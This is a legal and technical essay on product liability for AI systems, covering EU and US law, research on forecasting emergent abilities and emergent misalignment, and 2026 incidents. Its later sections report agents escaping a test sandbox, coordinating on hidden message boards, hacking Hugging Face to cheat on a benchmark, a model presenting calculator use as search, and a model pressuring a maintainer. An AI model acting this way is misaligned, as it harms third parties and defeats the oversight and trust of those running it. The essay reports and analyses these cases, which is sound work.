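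The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Its preamble names AI systems as an example and treats their developers as manufacturers. But the directive excludes information, which could matter a great deal for systems whose main output is text. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. Ramakrishnan cites a similar American case from 1991, in which an appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for a dangerously inaccurate encyclopedia of mushrooms.

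The directive leaves unclear whether a harmful chatbot answer should be treated as software or as information. The stronger argument is that the software is defective. The newspaper's advice about horseradish was wrong, but the newspaper was not defective as an object. A chatbot can't be separated from its answers in this way, because its function is to compose them.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public at large has a right to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer whose product has "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. This helps claimants, but courts use a preamble to interpret the articles, not as a separate rule. The passage also concerns products that change after sale.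 Many language models have fixed weights between updates, so an ability that a user discovers months later was probably there from the start. A claimant would then have to rely on the general standard of safety.

Under that standard, a developer can't protect itself with a long disclaimer. According to the preamble, a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product".

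The directive also extends how long manufacturers are responsible for a product. They can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They can't do this if the defect comes from software within their control, or from the lack of a safety update that they could have supplied. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore controls it for as long as anyone can use it.

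Claimants also get help with evidence. A court must presume that a product was defective if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The European Union's legislators gave the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. These rules will give European claimants by statute much of what Ramakrishnan wants American judges to develop through his malfunction doctrine.

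The directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that isn't used solely for work or to data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, the company has to rely on some other law.

### When nobody could have discovered the defect

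The *development-risk defence* is the directive's most important provision for unanticipated outputs. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". Courts look to the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse.

In a 1997 case about the old directive, an adviser to the Court of Justice explained what "accessible" means using the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal. He thought it would be unfair to expect a European manufacturer to know of it. A few AI companies hold much of the most advanced knowledge about how models fail. If one developer keeps a finding secret, its competitors could probably still use the defence, but that developer could not.

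It is harder to say when a defect in a model counts as discoverable. Suppose a user types an ordinary question a week after release and the model reveals a dangerous ability. The developer could have typed the same question before release. Even if no one thought of it, the defence covers only defects that nobody could have found. But the number of possible questions is practically unlimited. If a defect counted as discoverable whenever somebody could have typed the right one, the defence would almost never apply to AI. A court would probably have to decide whether the testing methods available at the time were likely to find the ability. The developer has the best chance if finding it took a technique that researchers invented later.

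The defence also depends on the date at which knowledge is judged. The European Union's directive refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". This makes more sense if knowledge gained after release counts, since the period of control would otherwise add nothing to this defence. One passage in the preamble also suggests this reading, because it mentions only the period of control. A developer that still runs its model would then lose the defence once researchers could discover the fault, and would have to fix the model or accept the risk. Developers will argue instead that the wording lets them choose the earlier date.

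Member states can restrict or remove the defence, within limits. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Hungary limits it for medicines, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. An AI developer could therefore avoid liability in Germany but be held liable in Finland for the same undiscoverable fault.

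The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late. When Reed Smith surveyed all 27 states, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, and twelve others had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no progress that the firm could find. Germany's parliament had scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the bill had passed. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). People in a country without a new law generally can't use the directive directly against a private company, but judges should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

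### American cases and statutes about AI products

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated the Lyft app as one, and a California trial court that refused to treat social media platforms as products but let negligence claims continue.

The leading case on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on its app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to proceed. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction will be hard to apply to a system that generates sentences. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective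 and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of releasing ChatGPT despite knowing of its dangers. Its claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, public nuisance, and strict liability for both defective design and failure to warn. The state alleges that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* adds that prosecutors had opened a separate criminal investigation the month before. They had read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University.

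Florida's lawyers allege, even in the strict liability claims, that OpenAI knew or should have known of the harms and that the damage was reasonably foreseeable. They may not have needed to allege this about the design, because in a 2015 asbestos case Florida's highest court preferred the consumer-expectations test to the American Law Institute's definition, which considers only foreseeable risks. But the state has reserved the right to seek punitive damages, and evidence of what a company knew makes those much more likely.

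The state also offers some odd examples of a safer design. It alleges that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer by listening to its own scientists and keeping its safety teams. These examples concern how the company was run rather than how the chatbot was designed, and they illustrate Ramakrishnan's criticism that lawyers have to present arguments about conduct as arguments about design. The state's complaint also relies on the defendants' own warnings that AI could lead to human extinction. A company that gives such warnings publicly will struggle to call its product's dangers unforeseeable. But extinction is a very different harm from bad advice to a teenager, and a court that describes the risk narrowly may give those warnings little weight.

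California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out an AI system's autonomy as a defence but expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In the solvent case, the firm could not defend itself in California by saying that the agent designed the compound on its own, but it could still argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the reaction with the gloves. The statute doesn't make anyone liable for unforeseeable harm.

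The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers under federal law for defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks that legislators should mostly leave new technologies to the general law of torts, contracts and crimes. He argues that legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, and that large companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. His objection applies more to a detailed federal scheme than to AB 316, which only takes one argument away from defendants. But leaving the matter to judges also has drawbacks. *Garcia* took more than a year to settle, and the law on whether a chatbot is a product is still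 unclear.

### Models that nobody sells

Even if AI models are products, American product liability applies only when someone sells or distributes them commercially. Ramakrishnan describes cases this rule excludes. A thief might steal a badly guarded model and use it to kill people, or a developer might give a dangerous model to an outside tester without noticing that a criminal works there. In neither case has the developer sold the model or distributed it commercially, so the victims would have to rely on negligence.

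Product liability also doesn't apply when a developer uses a model internally without selling it. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company uses an unreleased model on message boards to persuade people to buy its other chatbots. The model encourages one man's delusions about his brother, whom he then attacks. The brother can't bring a product claim because the company never sold the model. This gap may become more important, since many people in the industry expect some of the most serious risks to come from models that developers keep for their own use.

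Product liability is less certain to apply when a developer publishes a model's weights. If the developer does it for commercial advantage, a court might treat it as distribution. If not, product liability almost certainly doesn't apply. Judges could extend the law to cover free releases, but because product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who builds a free app on a published model might then become liable for the model's flaws. Ramakrishnan thinks this would be much harder to justify than holding the developer liable.

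The European Union's directive closes part of this gap. It treats anyone who develops a product "for their own use" as a manufacturer, and it covers products that a business puts into service without selling them. A company that uses its own unreleased model commercially in Europe could therefore be liable for a defect. But the first use must occur in the Union, so a model that an American developer runs only in the United States would probably fall outside the directive. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for its defects, but the software's developers are not.

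### Warnings after the sale

A maker that learns of a danger too late to change the product may still have to warn people about it. Under the American Law Institute's rule, which not every state follows, a seller must warn its customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. The rule sets four conditions: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify the people in danger and assume they are unaware of the risk, it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

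The second and third conditions are often hard to meet for a company that sells hammers. A developer that runs its own chatbot can meet them easily by sending a message to every account, and it can usually also change the model, which is better than a warning. A developer that has published its weights may not know who is using them and cannot correct the copies. The duty therefore falls most heavily on the developers best able to act on it. It also makes surprise a much weaker excuse once users have reported an unexpected ability, even if the developer could not have foreseen that ability at release.

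### The solvent as a defective product

The worker would most likely claim that the firm's solvent had a design or warning defect. To prove a design defect, she could point to the more expensive solvent that the firm wanted to replace, if it did the same job without harming anyone. To prove a warning defect in a state like California, she would need to show that the danger was knowable. The firm would answer that no scientist had described the reaction. She could reply that any competent laboratory could have found it by leaving the solvent in contact with common gloves and testing what came through. Her product claim would then depend on the same test that the firm hadn't run as her negligence claim does.

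European law would suit her better. Courts there must consider how products that people can be expected to use with the solvent, such as protective gloves, might affect it. She would not have to show that the firm was careless. To avoid liability, the firm would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the glove test would probably defeat that defence unless the reaction was so slow that no recognised test would have revealed it. In Finland the firm could not use this defence.

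The date of sale could also matter. A bottle of solvent leaves the maker's control once it is sold, unlike a model on the developer's servers. Suppose again that the firm first heard of damaged gloves in the third month. The firm could still argue that the danger was undiscoverable when it sold a bottle in the second month, but it would have to explain why it ignored the reports if it sold one in the sixth. In many American states, the worker could also argue that the firm should have warned its existing customers, whose addresses it presumably had.

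Her claim against the model's developer remains weak. The agent did what the firm asked, and an American court might treat the formula as information, like the encyclopedia of mushrooms. In Europe the result could depend on the form of the output. A report for a chemist to follow would probably be information, but a file that directly controlled an automated synthesis machine would be a "digital manufacturing file", which the directive counts as a product. She would still have to show that the developer, and not the firm, was the manufacturer of that file. The firm is liable anyway if the solvent is defective, so she would need to claim against the developer mainly if the firm could not pay.

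## Experiments on whether new AI abilities can be predicted

A negligence claim depends on what a reasonable developer would have expected, and the European defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what anyone could have found out. Machine-learning researchers have collected a fair amount of evidence on both, though mostly not for legal purposes. Some try to predict what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it. Others try to predict how a finished model will behave once millions of people use it. Forecasts about finished models matter more for liability, because a developer that failed to predict an ability can still find it by testing before release.

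### Sudden jumps in ability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared the scores of language models of different sizes on the same tests. They called an ability emergent if the smaller models lacked it and the larger ones had it. GPT-3 could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters (weights), when its scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have expected the larger ones to fail too.

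GPT-3's developers misjudged the effect of scale at least once. On a test of word meanings called Word in Context, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given only one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model without the design changes they had proposed, and it scored better than chance.

These results concern unanticipated abilities, not unanticipated harms. The models tested are long out of date, and current ones do three-digit arithmetic easily. But the debate Wei and colleagues started about whether anyone can predict new abilities continues.

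### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. A steady improvement at each step then looks like a leap on the whole task:

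| Accuracy at each step | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

As accuracy per step rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, the error rate halves each time, but success on the ten-step task rises more than fivefold overall. At 50% per step, the model would complete about one task in a thousand. A tester with a hundred questions would most likely record zero successes and conclude that the model lacked the ability.

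Schaeffer and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for each correct digit, arithmetic scores rose smoothly instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. They acknowledge that errors at different steps aren't independent, so calculations that assume independence are only approximate.

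Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could hide gradual progress, but they thought this explanation was incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to one of the smoother measures because a model can become more likely to produce the correct option without getting better at telling it apart from the wrong ones, which is what a multiple-choice test is meant to measure. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found jumps on two standard tests even when they used a continuous score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

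The scoring critique offers limited help to lawyers for an injured person. It implies that a developer who measured the right thing would have had some warning, but the developer would have needed to know which task to measure, and harm often comes from finished tasks. An agent that gets nine steps of a ten-step cyberattack right usually does little damage, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the victim. Snell and colleagues make a similar point about policy. The last column of the table also gives reason for concern about agents, whose tasks can run to a hundred steps or more. If reliability at each step rises slightly, from 95% to 99%, such an agent goes from almost always failing to succeeding more than a third of the time.

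### Forecasting an ability from smaller models

Snell and colleagues went on to ask whether one can tell from models that still fail a test when larger ones will pass it. They trained small models further on examples of the task, which is called *fine-tuning*, and found that these models began to succeed earlier than models that had only seen a few examples in their instructions. The more examples they used, the earlier the jump came. They described the pattern with a formula:

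E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

D is the number of training examples, and E is the point at which the ability appears. The researchers measured E by the model's *loss*, or how badly it predicts text, because loss falls steadily as models grow. They estimated k, α and C from the fine-tuned models, then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when a model without fine-tuning would succeed.

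On four standard tests the predictions came close, and in some cases they worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That is a small increase compared with the one within GPT-3, whose largest version took about 13 times as much computing power to train as the 13-billion-parameter version. Snell and colleagues also knew the four abilities would appear, because larger models already had them. A developer that never thought about chemistry would not have fine-tuned a small model on chemistry problems to make such a prediction.

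Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report a more pessimistic result in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the others, it got worse as the models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in method could change the trend. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but climbed steadily in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may fix some of these problems. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) has the more modest aim of predicting which of several models will do better at a task, rather than how well each will do.

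A developer could cite these results to show that no one could have predicted a particular ability from smaller models, and on present evidence that will often be true. But a developer that knows its forecasts often fail also has good reason to test the finished model thoroughly, and a court would probably give that more weight.

### Estimating rare behaviour before release

Tests of a finished model can miss rare harmful answers because users send far more queries than testers do. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer and people send it a million queries a day, it will give one such answer a day on average. A developer that tries a few thousand queries will almost certainly see none. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once a model is in use. *Estimating Rare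 Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with outputs as rare as one in a billion, which are too rare to find by repeated querying.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, a team mostly from Anthropic, forecast risks in large sets of queries from small tests. They estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, which is usually small but not zero, rather than just recording whether it did. They then used the ten riskiest queries in a small test to estimate how quickly the highest risk grows as the number of queries increases. From 900 queries they forecast the worst risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of settings the figure was 72%. Their errors were more often overestimates, which are safer than underestimates.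 A simpler statistical method underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

A prediction within a factor of ten is accurate enough for a court deciding whether a harm was a real possibility. The bigger weakness is that Jones and colleagues assumed people would keep asking the same sorts of question after release, but attackers change their approach and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When each model answered each request once, four of the five gave harmful answers to at most 1.6% of the requests. One of those four, Llama-3.1-8B, gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests when asked each one 10,000 times. Innocent-looking changes of wording also changed the risk greatly. For one request, they raised one model's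 estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to make such estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They built a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collected its harmful answers, and discounted each one by how much more likely the unsafe version was than the original to produce it. An answer 50 times more likely in the unsafe version would count for one-fiftieth. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an injured person's expert could use it only if the weights were public or the developer cooperated. They didn't test agents or models that reason at length before answering.

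OpenAI has tried a method closer to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and replaced the old model's last reply with one written by the new model. They used this to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and compared the predictions with its behavior after release. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

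When some kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble before, were right in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

Williams and colleagues greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to users as a search. OpenAI had earlier caught GPT-5.1 doing the same. They predicted 1.7 cases in every 100,000 replies, but there were about 35. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what users asked, so OpenAI may be able to fix it.

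The method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A service that handles a billion messages a day could therefore produce a harmful answer nearly 5,000 times a day without the simulation detecting it. OpenAI says other kinds of testing are still needed for such cases.

All these forecasts concern types of behaviour that the researchers had named beforehand. None predicts an exact output, and negligence law doesn't require that. The simulation can also expose behaviour nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues found that searching its results would have revealed the calculator trick before GPT-5.1 went on sale.

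### Narrow training that made models broadly harmful

The best-known recent surprise came in early 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes one answer: "Humans should be enslaved by AI." Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

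According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the team discovered the effect by chance. They also trained models to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger. Without it, those models behaved normally, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with many kinds of training data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times each, and between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than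 absurd ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training data.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model, using a tool that breaks its internal activity into about two million features. They checked which features became more active after the bad training, and found one, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made their answers less malicious. The training seems to have taught the model to play a bad character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in other models to web pages about villains and domination.

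Some researchers instead suspect that further training partly erases the safety training a model received earlier. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the bad training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how safe its answers to different questions were afterwards. This suggests that the original model and the new data both affect how safe the retrained model's answers are.

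Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from Stack Overflow. Answers that readers had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. If that holds up, a firm like the solvent maker could make its agent less safe by training it on well-regarded chemistry answers. Wang and colleagues found no such effect from correct answers written by a model and only a conditional effect from human-written data, so it is too early to say that firms should expect this.

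It is hard to establish whether experts could have predicted emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues say the results surprised them, and before publishing they surveyed AI safety researchers about how surprising the results were. The survey is better evidence than the team's own recollection. But a person who finds a result surprising might still have predicted it if asked the right question beforehand, and safety researchers don't necessarily expect the same things as ordinary developers.

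The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the surprise. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that found further training could make a model less safe, even when the new data was harmless. A developer in 2024 therefore had reason to expect that fine-tuning might reduce safety, but little reason to expect that training on insecure code would make a model advocate enslaving people. Emergent misalignment was perhaps, for a while, a rare case of a type of harm that nobody expected, but only if the harm is described that specifically.

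Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples reversed the damage from training on insecure code. Monitoring the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed the problem before it showed in the model's answers. A developer that skips such checks today can't easily claim that there was nothing it could have done.

### Whether fabrication is calculable

False citations, by contrast, are a type of harm that is now widely expected. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that some fabrication can be calculated from how language models work. Its physics-based analysis replaces a real model with a single *attention head*, the part of a language model that decides how much weight to give each earlier piece of text. Each kind of content gets a pair of numbers, such as (0.8, 0) for sound legal reasoning and (0.9, 0.5) for invented cases. At each step, the simplified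 model averages the text so far and picks the kind of content that best matches the average. In a simulated legal brief, it produces six pieces of correct analysis and then invents a case.

The calculation is right, but it depends heavily on the numbers. After a long run of correct reasoning, the average approaches (0.8, 0). Correct reasoning then scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and an invented case scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the model always starts inventing cases eventually. With these numbers, the difficult legal question in the prompt delays fabrication, although the paper says it pulls the model towards it. If only the question is removed, the model invents a case after two correct steps instead of six.

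The simplified model shows that a mechanism with no randomness can write accurately for some time and then make things up, which is a reason for lawyers to check more than the first few citations. But nobody can do the same calculation for a real model with billions of weights, and the calculation does not identify which citation will be false. Lawyers have already filed many briefs that cite invented cases, and these briefs give courts better evidence that fabrication is foreseeable.

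### From surprise to common knowledge

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident, and little more than a year later it was a routine laboratory test. OpenAI had reproduced it by June 2025, and a popular science magazine had covered it by August. In 2026 researchers were creating misaligned models on purpose to study them. Thinking of the possibility had been the hard part; once somebody had described it, any competent team could check for it with a few thousand training examples and a list of questions.

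The date of a developer's decision therefore matters a great deal. A company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code in January 2025 and released it could fairly say that nobody had warned of the result, but one that did so in late 2026 could not. The effect of a published warning also depends on the legal standard. A single paper might defeat the European defence. In a negligence case, the same paper would count for more against the developer of a leading model than against a solvent manufacturer that had adapted one for its chemists.

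A successful forecast in a laboratory is only weak evidence that a developer could have predicted the same output. Researchers usually test their methods on abilities and failures they already know about, while a developer has to decide what to look for. Researchers may also have better data. When OpenAI used its own recent conversations, its forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 when it used a public collection of conversations. A small developer without millions of users would have to rely on something like the public data. A method published in June 2026 also does not show what a reasonable developer should have done a year earlier.

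A failed forecast doesn't excuse a developer either. OpenAI was wrong about how often GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser, but it had known for months that its models might do so. In negligence law, the rate of misuse affects how much a company should spend on prevention, but has little bearing on whether the company could foresee the problem.

A company's forecasts about its own model show what it believed, so plaintiffs can use them like any other record of its testing. If the company predicted that a dangerous behaviour would be very rare, but it occurred 20 times as often as predicted, the company could argue that it took reasonable care and made an honest mistake. The plaintiffs would then ask how large its earlier errors had been and whether it had left any margin for them.

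## Incidents of 2026 and what developers knew beforehand

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into other people's computer systems. A negligence case depends partly on what a company's staff had seen before the harm. For the largest of these incidents, the public record shows what staff had seen and when, which laboratory forecasts can't show.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

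In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model it didn't intend to release, could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of their safeguards so that the test, called ExploitGym, would show their full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. The models escaped that environment, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report of 26 August that they downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found they had also reached five customer datasets.

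Agents had been trying to reach the internet for two months. On 8 May, during training, an agent that needed a file from the internet tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages. Within a week, other agents were using the same service to leave one another notes, which grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. OpenAI reconstructed much of this timeline afterwards, so the timeline alone doesn't prove what anyone knew in May. But an internal team did notice the use of the message board and some forbidden internet access at around that time.

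On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the message board and moving through the network, and advised that the run did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led them to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents set up a new message board and began getting onto the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software.

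According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the earlier message board on 5 and 6 July, or see the significance of the agents' messages. In court this would probably be a weak excuse, because American law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company. OpenAI has a better argument that the alerts look more ominous in hindsight, since the person on call on 27 June saw only one of them and didn't know that a break-in would follow. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

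OpenAI was also slow to find out what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert showed that agents were attacking OpenAI's research systems. While looking into this, its staff found login details for Hugging Face accounts, and on 20 July the two companies realised they had probably been investigating the same attack.

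OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They wrote that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, according to the start of their report, reproduced by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports under the same title that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used the new message board. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked throughout ExploitGym, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. About 700 took part in the attack, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the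 findings by the Italian website noze.

The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. Either way, the agents were trying to beat the test without doing what it asked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This limitation is more serious than the disagreement about motive, because that week includes the attack but not the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The public therefore has good independent evidence of what the agents did, but depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account for what its staff knew beforehand.

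### A new route and a familiar kind of behaviour

OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. It blames a rare combination of circumstances: some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models had learned to persist for a long time, and messages from some agents drew others away from their assigned work.

Nobody knew about the second flaw in the software, and few people would have expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves through a service meant for delivering packages. But the behaviour itself was much more familiar. Researchers call it *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way that the people who set the task didn't intend. OpenAI says that it published work on reward hacking a decade ago and that every current leading model does it.

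The impossible tasks were also partly foreseeable. ExploitGym says that some of its tasks may have no solution. When OpenAI checked, it found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

As with the boy and the paraffin lamp, the result depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. The broad description has unusually strong support here because OpenAI had built the isolated environment partly to prevent unauthorised connections to the outside, so it can hardly say that it never thought of that danger.

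OpenAI would do better to argue that it took reasonable care. It had several layers of protection, and it dealt with the first flaw within two days of the July alert. But ExploitGym measures how well models find and exploit software flaws, and after agents had broken through the package service once, it was risky to assume that they wouldn't find another way through.

A plaintiff could also point to precautions OpenAI didn't use. In experiments after the break-in, the company found that the standard instructions and tools from its commercial products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. An automatic reviewer that it offers customers would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. These results are preliminary, and testers have to remove some safeguards to measure a model's full ability. But a reviewer that only raised alarms would presumably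 not have spoiled the measurement.

### Anthropic's incidents and a British government test

Nine days after OpenAI announced the break-in, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched its records of past tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The testers had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in another company's test environment had connected them to the open internet (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

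Anthropic added a fourth case on 9 September. Its first search, which used AI agents to check 141,000 transcripts, had missed this case, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. A misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why it kept attacking them. In September, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes this as contradicting what the company had said in July. The difference could matter in court, because a configuration error is an ordinary human mistake, possibly the outside company's. If a model ignores signs that it is attacking real people, the victim has more reason to blame the developer that trained it.

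The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access in a July test that also had cyber safeguards off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

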